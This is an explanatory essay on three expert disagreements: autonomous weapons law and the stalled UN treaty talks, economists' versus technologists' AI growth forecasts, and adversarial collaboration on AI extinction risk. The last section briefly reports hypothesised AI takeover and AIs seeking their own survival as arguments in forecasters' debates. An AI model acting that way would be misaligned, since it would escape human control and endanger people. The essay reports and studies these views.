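Human rights lawyers argued for a ban on autonomous weapons, while the law professors Schmitt, Anderson and Waxman argued against one. The roboticists Sharkey and Arkin also disagreed with each other. These half a dozen prominent authors are not a representative sample, but their disagreements show that people's positions did not simply follow from their training in law or engineering.

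Profession was a better guide to vocabulary than to opinion. The lawyers wrote about liability and about weapons that are unlawful in themselves, while the roboticists wrote about sensors and software. Even this difference was only a tendency, since both roboticists organised their arguments around the laws of war.

Lawyers and roboticists also relied on each other's work. Anderson and Waxman wrote that leading roboticists were working on algorithms for distinction and proportionality. Sharkey objected that they cited only one roboticist, Arkin, whose software design relied on information from other systems that nobody had built yet. Arkin himself called his work "baby-steps" and had tested his prototype only in simulation. Arkin, for his part, cited Anderson and Waxman for the view that existing law might be adequate. A lawyer who relies on one roboticist also adopts that roboticist's forecast,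 perhaps without noticing how uncertain it is.

Sharkey thought that language created some of the disagreement. Calling a robot "ethical" or "humane", he argued, leads people to credit it with moral reasoning that it doesn't have. He gave the example of a care home whose owner turns down the heating to save money, until the law forces the owner to install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical. That seems right, but Arkin's forecast doesn't depend on calling robots ethical. In principle, a test could show whether a robot on a given mission would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

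### The UN talks

The dispute reached governments quickly. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was launched in April 2013. That November, 117 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, agreed to hold an expert meeting in May 2014. In 2019 the parties reaffirmed that the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons.

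This did not settle whether new rules were needed, because opponents of new rules can say that the law already covers the problem, while supporters of a treaty can say that the law needs spelling out. According to ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023), the convention's expert group had produced an outline of non-binding prohibitions and limits after nearly ten years of discussion. Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that in October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked governments to finish negotiating a binding treaty by 2026.

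Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without authorising treaty negotiations. The convention works by consensus, and the US, Russia and other military powers were opposed. Its 128 parties instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "instrument", and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, although Jurist describes them as supporting one or being open to negotiating it.

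Jurist presents the deadlock as a legal dispute. Russia maintained that existing law already governs these weapons, the US preferred voluntary norms, and most governments replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. A better capability forecast probably would not have broken the deadlock. Russia also cited an earlier paper of its own that argued for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. A government that expects autonomous weapons to win battles has a reason to preserve its freedom to use them, however well or badly they recognise civilians, and that reason grows stronger the more capable it expects them to be. This is a guess about motives, but it would explain why more than a decade of expert meetings produced no agreement.

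### Did progress in AI change anyone's mind?

Technical progress seems to have made supporters of a treaty more impatient, but no prominent participant appears to have switched sides because of it. In 2025 the ICRC warned that technology was moving "at lightning speed" and that the time for effective rules was running out. Before the 2026 conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction would leave civilians exposed to rapidly advancing military technology.

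Nobody has settled the forecast that Arkin and Sharkey disputed. Some of Sharkey's 2012 reasoning is out of date. Image recognition can now do far more than detect a human, and programmers no longer need to start with a complete definition of a civilian, because modern systems learn from examples. But a system that classifies photographs well may still fail to recognise a surrender through smoke when an enemy is trying to fool it. The ICRC argued in a 2025 paper that deception, hacking and unpredictable surroundings make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. A fair test of Arkin's claim would compare machines with soldiers on the same missions and count unlawful attacks by each.

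Battlefield evidence is also scarce. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that, according to experts, there had been no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target humans directly. Anti-personnel mines, however, meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon and have killed people for generations. According to the ICRC's paper, militaries generally use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present and nearly always with a human supervisor who can intervene. This record provides little evidence of how well such weapons would distinguish civilians from fighters in a town.

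The public case for new rules now relies more on principle. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) called for human control on ethical as well as legal grounds. Peter Maurer, the ICRC's president until 2022, said that an algorithm "should not determine who lives or dies", and that people should ask what these technologies ought to do as well as what they can do. In their August 2026 appeal, Guterres and Spoljaric warned of "a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). This is a change of emphasis rather than a new argument adopted as machines got better, because ICRAC had already proposed in 2009, three years before *Losing Humanity*, that nobody should let machines make the decision to kill people.

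People still argue about whether machines could comply with the law, but the legal argument now depends less on a forecast. In 2012, Human Rights Watch asked whether a robot could apply the rules. The ICRC's 2025 paper starts from the view that the rules bind human commanders and fighters, who must judge for themselves whether each attack is lawful and remain accountable for that judgement. On this view, a machine's accuracy still matters, because a commander can't make this judgement about a weapon whose effects are unpredictable, but even a very accurate machine can't take over the duty. Whether the law requires this, and how specific the human judgement must be, are disputed legal questions that benchmarks can't resolve.

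The two sides favour similar restrictions. Arkin wanted these weapons used only on narrow missions, in wars between states where civilians are less likely to be nearby, alongside soldiers and with a human override. The ICRC (2022) suggested confining them to places without civilians, limiting how long and how widely they operate, and ensuring that a person can supervise them and switch them off. The two sides differ most clearly over human targets. The ICRC suggested limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, while Arkin's examples of suitable missions included clearing rooms and countering snipers. A machine that recognised surrender more reliably than soldiers do would greatly strengthen his case for those missions but would not persuade Sparrow.

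## Do economists and technologists disagree about AI or about the economy?

Economists and technologists disagree about both, but the most detailed survey on the question found far more disagreement about the economy. Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Economists made most of the low forecasts, while double-digit predictions are common among people who work in AI. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks 30% is possible.

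A government that expected 30% growth from AI would write a very different budget from one that expected an extra tenth of a percentage point. Progress in AI will eventually settle the argument between economists and technologists if they disagree only about how capable AI will become. They could still disagree after capable AI exists if the dispute is about its effect on the economy.

### The case that they disagree about AI

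In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham compared 14 growth forecasts and set out the assumptions behind most of them. He concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". In his view, forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI capabilities will progress, and less about how fast companies will adopt AI or how well its services can replace human ones. Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and colleagues quote this conclusion and dispute it in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

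Economists can reach very different forecasts without disagreeing about how growth works, because they assume AI will do different shares of the work. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, starts from an estimate that AI could affect 20% of US work tasks. He assumes that companies will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks, and that AI will save 27% of the labour cost of each. The result is a productivity gain of at most 0.71% over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assume in one scenario that AI will be able to do every task within 20 years. In that scenario, growth is about 18% a year and wages fall by about 85%.

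Forecasters who use the same formula can reach very different estimates. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's framework with their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times his figure.

But some of these inputs describe companies as much as AI. The share of tasks that firms can *profitably* automate within ten years depends on wages, installation costs and managers' habits, so it mixes capability with diffusion. The models also make different economic assumptions. In GATE, a growth model from the research group Epoch AI, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. That share of tasks is six or seven times Acemoglu's, but the growth is more than 200 times what AI adds in his model. GATE allows investment in computing to exceed 10% of world output, and whether investors would spend that much is a question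 about the economy. A model's output also isn't always its author's forecast. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he doesn't personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

Published forecasts also can't show what Acemoglu would predict if he accepted Korinek and Suh's assumption about AI, because he never had to make that prediction. To find out, someone has to ask economists and technologists to forecast the economy under the same assumption about AI.

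### Holding the capability fixed

Karger and colleagues did this between October 2025 and February 2026. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 policy researchers), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. Everyone forecast economic outcomes under three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- Slow: AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes.
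- Moderate: AI can handle almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days and draft novels that a mainstream publisher would accept, and cars can drive themselves anywhere a person can.
- Rapid: no freelance programmer can outperform AI, automated researchers compress years of work into months or days, AI agents manage companies as well as highly competent chief executives, and robots can fix the plumbing in any home.

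A capability counts only if AI can do the work about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional. It counts even if no one uses it, so respondents have to judge for themselves how widely AI will be adopted.

The average economist gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Yet the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year from 2025 to 2029, barely above the recent average of 2.4%. The median growth forecast was 2.0% under the slow scenario, 2.6% under the moderate one and 3.3% under the rapid one.

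This is close to a swap test. When economists have to assume the AI progress that technologists expect, they raise their growth forecast by less than one percentage point. Under the rapid scenario, their forecast for 2045–2049 rises from 2.5% to 3.5% a year, which would make the US economy 25% larger by 2050. That is a large gain, but 3.5% is still far below growth of 18% or 30% a year.

In their written reasons, economists most often said that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to show up in productivity figures. They also expected ageing populations and trade wars to hold growth back, and noted that power stations, data centres and robotic factories take years to build. Some thought rapid AI progress could damage growth by causing unrest or driving large numbers of people out of work.

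### Splitting the disagreement with two invented forecasters

A gap between two growth forecasts can come from different probabilities of rapid AI or from different views of what rapid AI would do. To separate these, Karger and colleagues use a variance decomposition, which they explain with two invented forecasters. (They merge the slow and moderate scenarios into one.)

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth if not | Overall mean |
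|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8% | 2% | 4.4% |
| B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% | 2.76% |

The overall mean weights each growth rate by its probability, so A's is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4. If A adopts B's probability but keeps the same views about growth, A's mean falls to 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.6, slightly below B's. If A instead keeps the 40% and adopts B's views about growth, the mean is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 3.84, still more than a point above B's. The gap between A and B therefore comes mainly from their different capability forecasts.

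With dozens of forecasters, pairwise swaps become unmanageable, so the decomposition works on all the forecasts at once. Imagine picking a forecaster at random, then picking a scenario using that person's probabilities, then picking a growth rate from the range that person considers plausible in that scenario. After many rounds, the growth rates have a certain variance, meaning the average squared distance from their mean. The decomposition divides this variance in three steps:

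1. Compare the scenarios. The growth rates from the rapid scenario average 7.6%, nearer to A's 8% than to B's 6%, because A gives that scenario four times the probability and so supplies four-fifths of them. The other growth rates average 2.24%. This difference between scenarios produces 89% of the variance.
2. Divide that 89%. If A and B both used the shared averages of 7.6% and 2.24%, and differed only in their probabilities, their means would be 4.38% and 2.78%. That gap produces 11% of the total variance, and it measures disagreement about capability. The other 78% comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen.
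3. Divide the 11% left over from the first step. About 3% of the total arises because A and B expect different growth in the same scenario, which is disagreement about effects. The remaining 8% is each forecaster's own uncertainty about growth once the scenario is known.

The real economists are very different from the invented A and B. The table compares A and B with two of the actual results. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

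| Source of variance | A and B, growth | Economists, growth 2025–2029 | Economists, participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about capability | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Disagreement about effects, given capability | 3% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about capability | 78% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Own uncertainty about effects | 8% | 78.7% | 56.7% |

Economists' disagreement about AI's economic effects contributes about 50 times as much variance to their growth forecasts as their disagreement about AI capability does, and about 200 times as much to their forecasts of labor force participation in 2050. Each economist's own uncertainty contributes more than either kind of disagreement. If every economist adopted the same forecast, with a typical amount of uncertainty, more than four-fifths of the variance in the growth forecasts would remain.

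### Why the capability share is so small

Economists disagree about AI. The middle half of them gave the slow scenario probabilities ranging from 17% to 60%. The 0.3% means that this disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts.

A difference in the probability assigned to rapid progress changes the mean growth forecast by that difference multiplied by the gap in growth between the scenarios. A and B are 30 percentage points apart on rapid progress, and each thinks it would add several points of growth, so their means are 1.64 points apart. The median economist expects growth of 3.3% in the rapid scenario and an average of roughly 2.3% across the other two. With those growth rates, A's mean would be 2.7% and B's 2.4%, so the same disagreement about AI would put them only 0.3 points apart.

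The capability share is small largely because economists agree that even extraordinary AI would raise growth by about a percentage point. A technologist who rejects that belief has no reason to accept that capability is a side issue. But the technologist also can't win economists over with better evidence of AI progress alone. Even if every economist became certain of the rapid scenario, the median growth forecast would rise by less than a percentage point. Earlier attempts to persuade people across the divide over AI risk also mostly failed.

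A simpler comparison that doesn't depend on the decomposition gives a similar result. Economists who gave the rapid scenario an above-median probability forecast growth of 2.6% a year to 2029, against 2.2% for the rest, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily. When LEAP asked its panellists some of the same questions in February 2026, the median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the original survey, but the median growth forecast was still 2.5%. This is consistent with the earlier results, though the comparison is loose because the two surveys had different respondents.

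### Could the scenarios have produced the result?

Merging the slow and moderate scenarios hides some disagreement about capability, since economists who expect slow progress count as agreeing with those who expect moderate progress. This probably doesn't matter much for growth, because the two scenarios' median forecasts are only 0.6 points apart. By a rough calculation, separating them would add one or two percentage points to the capability share, and disagreement about effects would still be several times larger.

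It is harder to know whether respondents pictured the same AI. Each scenario bundles research, coding, creative work and robotics, and the rapid one has no upper limit. One economist may imagine AI that barely meets the description, while another imagines AI that far exceeds it. Any difference in their growth forecasts then counts as disagreement about AI's effects, even though it comes from different assumptions about capability. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think it had a limited effect, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

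That is only partly reassuring, because forecasters can depart in the same direction by very different amounts. About 23% of economists forecast growth of at least 5% in the rapid scenario. This group's median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 under that scenario was 46.6%, compared with 58% among the other economists. The group may have a different theory of how automation affects jobs, or it may have imagined more powerful machines.

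The dates are probably a more serious problem. The scenarios describe AI at the *end* of 2030, but the growth question covers the five years up to the *beginning* of 2030, so respondents had to forecast growth for a period that ends before the AI has to exist. Even someone who expects rapid AI to cause an enormous boom could reasonably put most of it after 2030, which lowers the capability share.

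The forecasts for 2050 have the opposite defect, because the scenarios describe AI progress only to 2030. Two people who both assume slow progress until then may still disagree about later progress, with one expecting AI to outperform everyone by 2040 and the other expecting it to stall. If they forecast different participation rates for 2050, the decomposition attributes the gap to disagreement about AI's economic effects, when much of it could come from disagreement about capability in the 2030s and 2040s. The 39.7% for participation is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the disagreement about economics.

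Two features of the survey may also have made the forecasts look more moderate than respondents' real beliefs. The forecasting page displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to it. The researchers also capped growth at 10% when they pooled the forecasts, to stop a few extreme answers from dominating the variance. The cap is sensible for most purposes, but the public argument is about those extreme answers.

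The disagreement is still not only about AI. Economists gave quite different growth forecasts even for scenarios that described AI's abilities in some detail, and their written reasons were mostly about adoption, demography and investment. But the direction of the 50 to 1 ratio is much more trustworthy than its size.

### Economists and AI experts in the same scenario

The decomposition so far covers only disagreement among economists. When Karger and colleagues pooled economists with AI experts, the result for growth to 2029 barely changed. Disagreement about capability accounted for 0.4% of the variance, and disagreement about effects accounted for 15.5%. The two groups' median forecasts are also closer than the public debate suggests, at least in the near term.

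| Median forecast | Economists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the rapid scenario | 10% | 15% |
| Annual growth 2025–2029, if rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Annual growth 2045–2049, if rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Unemployment in 2050, if rapid | 6% | 8% |
| Workers' share of national income in 2050, if rapid | 45% | 40% |
| Labour force participation in 2050, if rapid | 55% | 54% |

The gap in long-run growth is the largest, and it extends beyond the rapid scenario. AI experts also expected more growth in 2045–2049 after slow progress (2.6% against 2.0%) and after moderate progress (4.0% against 2.8%). This looks like a disagreement about economics, but it could equally mean that AI experts expect more progress after 2030 whatever happens before then.

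Medians don't show the views of the respondents who most resemble the public technologists. If progress is rapid, the middle half of economists expected growth of 3.0% to 4.5% in 2045–2049. The middle half of AI experts expected 3.1% to 10%, so about a quarter of them were at or above the bottom of Amodei's range. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some of the respondents with the highest overall growth forecasts expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh every demographic or political obstacle. Others doubted that US GDP would still mean much in such a world. Economists in general also thought AI was most likely to raise growth through scientific research, so both sides would be interested in measurements of how much AI speeds up research and how soon the results reach factories and hospitals.

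The sample can't represent the most vocal people on either side. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, of whom 121 took part, spending an average of eight hours on the survey. Only two of the economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known people. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and continent, but not the AI experts' answers. The sample included 27 employees of AI companies, too few to support many conclusions about the industry.

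Cunningham and Karger et al. could therefore both be right about the people they studied. Published forecasts rest on very different assumptions about how much work AI will do, and those assumptions explain much of the spread between them. Ordinary economists and AI experts hold less extreme views of capability, and they still disagree about the economic result when they work from a common description of the AI.

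A debate in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* shows that committed advocates also disagree about the economy. Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, and Matt Clancy, an economist, discussed an economy in which AI automates the vast majority of the tasks people do now. Besiroglu gave a 65% chance that growth would then become explosive, at something like 20% a year. Clancy gave 10–20%, and thought any explosive growth would probably be at the low end. Both took the AI capability as given, so no benchmark result could resolve their disagreement.

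### Support for six policies

Growth forecasts do not by themselves settle which policies to adopt. Karger and colleagues also asked respondents how six US policies would change growth and participation, and whether the government should adopt them. The table gives the economists' median forecasts for 2030, in percentage points, and the share of economists and of the public in favour of each policy.

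| Policy | Effect on annual growth | Effect on participation | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | +0.1 | +0.5 | 72% | 79% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 0 | 0 | 62% | 64% |
| "Manhattan Project" for AI, at about $120 billion a year | +0.3 | 0 | 56% | 45% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 0 | −2 | 37% | 48% |
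| Tax on heavy electricity use by AI | 0 | 0 | 31% | 55% |
| Guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | 0 | +1 | 14% | 57% |

Support for the policies did not simply match these forecasts. Economists expected the job guarantee to raise participation the most and not to reduce growth, but they supported it least. They expected neither unemployment insurance nor the electricity tax to affect growth or participation, yet twice as many supported the insurance as the tax.

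Comparing groups gives the same impression. The public was only a little more optimistic than economists about the job guarantee, with a median forecast of 2 extra points of participation and 0.1 of growth, but it was four times as likely to support it. AI experts thought the Manhattan Project would raise growth by 0.4 to 0.5 points, more than economists expected, but only 35% of them supported it. Some may dislike government direction of research, and others may not want faster AI progress.

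Values probably explain some of the rest, as they seemed to for the labour economists whom Fuchs and colleagues surveyed about the minimum wage. Several economists backed the unemployment insurance because it would protect people through a job loss, whatever it did to GDP. But critics of the job guarantee mostly made predictions, expecting the government to create unproductive work and draw people away from better jobs. Two medians for 2030 can't capture every consequence that matters to an economist, so a policy with a forecast effect of zero may still look harmful for empirical reasons.

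The survey also doesn't show whether a different capability forecast would change anyone's support for a policy. Some economists wrote that a job guarantee could help growth if AI destroyed the demand for human labour, and some respondents thought rapid progress would make a basic income inevitable. Karger and colleagues asked what effects each policy would have in the rapid scenario, but asked about support only once, without specifying a scenario. Asking about support again, this time assuming rapid progress, would show how many of the 57% of economists who rejected the job guarantee would still reject it.

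## Does adversarial collaboration change forecasts of AI risk?

Adversarial collaboration hardly changed forecasts of AI risk in the best-documented attempt. Before eight weeks of structured argument in 2023, the median sceptic put the chance of AI wiping out or permanently crippling humanity by 2100 at 0.1%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. Afterwards, the sceptics' median was almost the same and the worried group's was 20%. Several participants who had changed their forecasts credited the news rather than the discussion.

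The surveys of economists and AI experts recorded what each group believed, but not whether the two groups would still disagree after a long conversation. Adversarial collaboration can show this, but it comes from a field where opponents can usually run an experiment at the end.

### How the method works in psychology

Scientists who disagree usually run separate studies, each designed to suit one theory, and then criticise one another's results. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman urged opponents to design the decisive study together. He argued in 2003 that this would bring research closer to "the ideal of science as a cumulative social product".

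Daniel Kahneman had tried adversarial collaboration himself with Ralph Hertwig, in work they published in 2001. They disagreed about a well-known mistake. After reading about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, many people judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller at all. Hertwig expected the mistake to disappear if researchers asked how many out of 100 such women fit each description, and Kahneman did not. They agreed on the experiments in advance, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and the results did not fully support either man's prediction.

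In an earlier dispute, in the 1980s, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had opposite results on whether people perform better when they help to set their own goals. They designed joint experiments with Edwin Locke as mediator, and traced most of the conflict to differences in their instructions. Erez had curtly told people what their goal was, while Latham had given them a reason for it.

A recent case from psychology shows the procedure in more detail. Psychologists have long argued about whether conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals, the two are equally rigid, or extremists on both sides are the rigid ones. For *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right …*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) assembled a team that included published supporters of each view. The rivals listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and struck out every one that any of them considered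 flawed. The only one left was how far people change a political belief after seeing evidence. A pretest on about 2,000 people helped the team choose statements that favoured neither side, and a researcher who had championed none of the three theories analysed the data.

Among 6,181 Americans, a one-standard-deviation increase in conservatism was associated with at most about 1 point less belief change on a scale from −100 to 100, and the same increase in extremism with 1 to 1.5 points less. All the rivals accepted these numbers. But they had deliberately not decided in advance how large an effect would matter, and they expected supporters of the first theory to read the result as support and supporters of the second to read it as nearly zero.

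People rarely give up their theories, even with data. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 researchers from 13 collaborations. About 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One researcher wrote that people don't change their minds much: "They just open them a little wider." The sample covers only successful projects, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

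People who disagree about AI risk can't settle the dispute with an experiment, since nothing they do this year will reveal what AI does by 2100. They can look for a test that gives results sooner, but it may not address their main disagreement. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from a collaboration between rival theorists of consciousness, describes how researchers who insist on a test for which every theory makes a prediction may end up testing something peripheral.

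### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other threats to humanity. They answered dozens of questions and read one another's explanations. The organisers rewarded participants for reasoning clearly and for predicting the other group's forecasts, on the theory that doing so requires understanding that group's most persuasive arguments.

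The two groups still didn't converge. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports their forecasts on one question, the chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster started at 5% and finished at 2.5%, while the median AI expert stayed at 25%, so the difference grew from fivefold to tenfold.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the median AI expert put the probability of extinction due to AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups' near-term forecasts were often much closer. The experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters expected it in 2035, but AI reached that standard in 2025.

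Several readers and participants blamed the format. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them alongside a dozen other questions. One participant reported that discussion tailed off. Another had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and admitted being unprepared to explain why AI deserved more attention after spending so long among people who took this for granted. If these critics were right, the forecasts of a smaller group with more time and better advocates should have moved closer together.

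### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

Rosenberg and colleagues tested this with 22 people in April and May 2023, and *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version of the study in 2025. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasoning well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%.

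The organisers paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Most of the argument took place on a private forum, where moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when people became combative. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes.

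The forecast was about whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse so severe that for at least a million years the population stays below one million or annual world output stays below $1 trillion. This strict definition excludes a case in which AI seizes power but leaves most people alive.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
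|---|---|---|
| Median before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean after | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range after | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The two groups' medians moved slightly towards each other, but the sceptics' mean went down, away from the concerned group. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one.

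The discussions probably caused little of that movement. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and the public and regulators were starting to react. Three of the six who became less worried said governments or the public were taking the danger more seriously than they had expected, and one of the three cut a forecast from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. A fifth now thought an AI takeover without a catastrophe was more likely, and the sixth gave no reason. The study also had no comparison group of people who made the same forecasts without the discussions, so even the small convergence could have happened without them.

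### Where the two groups agreed

Both sides thought very capable AI was likely this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. In the terms of the break-even example, the two sides had nearly the same *p* but very different views of what would follow.

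Despite this agreement, the two groups disagreed about dates. Two people can both give such AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 even if one expects it in 2035 and the other in 2095. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics answered "never". They expected a long tail of important tasks to keep needing people, robotics to lag behind reasoning, and societies to hold some systems back. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

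The two groups came closer to agreeing about a wider set of harms over a longer period. One participant suggested a survey on long-term outcomes, which covered the possibility that AI would cause extinction, halve the population, or bring average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| Median chance of at least one of these harms | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
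| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

(The columns need not add up to 100%, because each figure is a separate median.) Over a thousand years, the sceptics gave severe harm a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. Nobody has a record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, and many participants said they had little confidence in their long-range numbers. But it is hard to describe the sceptics as thinking AI is harmless, given these answers.

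Part of the original gap also comes from the strict definition of existential catastrophe. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, about ten times the sceptics' figure for existential catastrophe. The concerned group gave 32%, so a wide gap remained.

A gap this wide might not matter for policy. One sceptic wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity just as they would to a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". Exchanging forecasts with the other side would not change that person's view of how governments should respond. The study collected forecasts, not opinions on particular rules, so it can't show how many of the others would agree.

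### Had they understood each other?

At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. The table compares the main points each group made for its own view with the points its opponents attributed to it.

| Argument | Did the other side list it? |
|---|---|
| *Sceptics:* many things would have to go wrong in a short time | Yes |
| *Sceptics:* killing everyone is hard | Yes |
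| *Sceptics:* the case rests on theory, with few real examples | Yes |
| *Sceptics:* people will probably learn to control AI | Yes, roughly |
| *Sceptics:* little evidence shows that AI will want to harm large numbers of people | Not separately |
| *Sceptics:* 2100 is too soon | No |
| *Concerned:* survival needs many things to go right | No |
| *Concerned:* past frequencies are a poor guide to something unprecedented | Yes |
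| *Concerned:* progress is fast | Yes |
| *Concerned:* AIs with different goals would seek some of the same things, such as survival | Yes |
| *Concerned:* nobody knows how to make AI pursue the goals people intend | Yes |
| *Concerned:* competition makes developers careless | Yes |

This is a good result for two groups that disagree by a factor of more than a hundred, and it seriously weakens the idea that they had never heard each other's case. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence moderate. They themselves judged how well the lists matched, and didn't directly ask participants whether the other side had understood them. Some participants complained of misunderstandings. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied, while in the concerned group six were satisfied and three were not.

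The missing items may also matter. If the sceptics never understood the argument that *survival* is what requires many things to go right, they missed the concerned group's reason for starting from a high number. But it would be surprising if, after 80 hours, they still didn't know the one argument that would have moved them from 0.1% to 20%.

### Weak arguments and different starting points

The Asterisk essay, written by a sceptic about explosive growth who took part in the magazine's 2023 debate on the subject, offers a simpler explanation. It argues that the evidence on both sides is weak, so it shouldn't move anyone far from where they started. Economic models are one example. In a 2026 paper by the economists Jones and Tonetti, growth heads towards infinity under some assumptions about AI and continues as usual under others, so readers can keep whichever assumptions they already found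 plausible.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, makes this more precise:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely a piece of evidence is if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. The median sceptic began at 0.1%, which is odds of 1 to 999, and the median concerned participant began at 25%, or 1 to 3. If both hear evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, the sceptic moves to 0.2% and the concerned participant to 40%. Both have correctly doubled their odds, yet the gap between them has grown from about 25 percentage points to about 40. Raising the sceptic to 20% would take a likelihood ratio of about 250, and it is hard to think of an argument about events in 2100 that would justify one that high.

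People can therefore keep disagreeing without any of them being unreasonable. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people can't go on disagreeing if they start from identical beliefs, know each other's current probabilities and know each other to be rational. But identical starting beliefs are a strong assumption, and the participants in 2023 clearly didn't have them. Many sceptics reasoned from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

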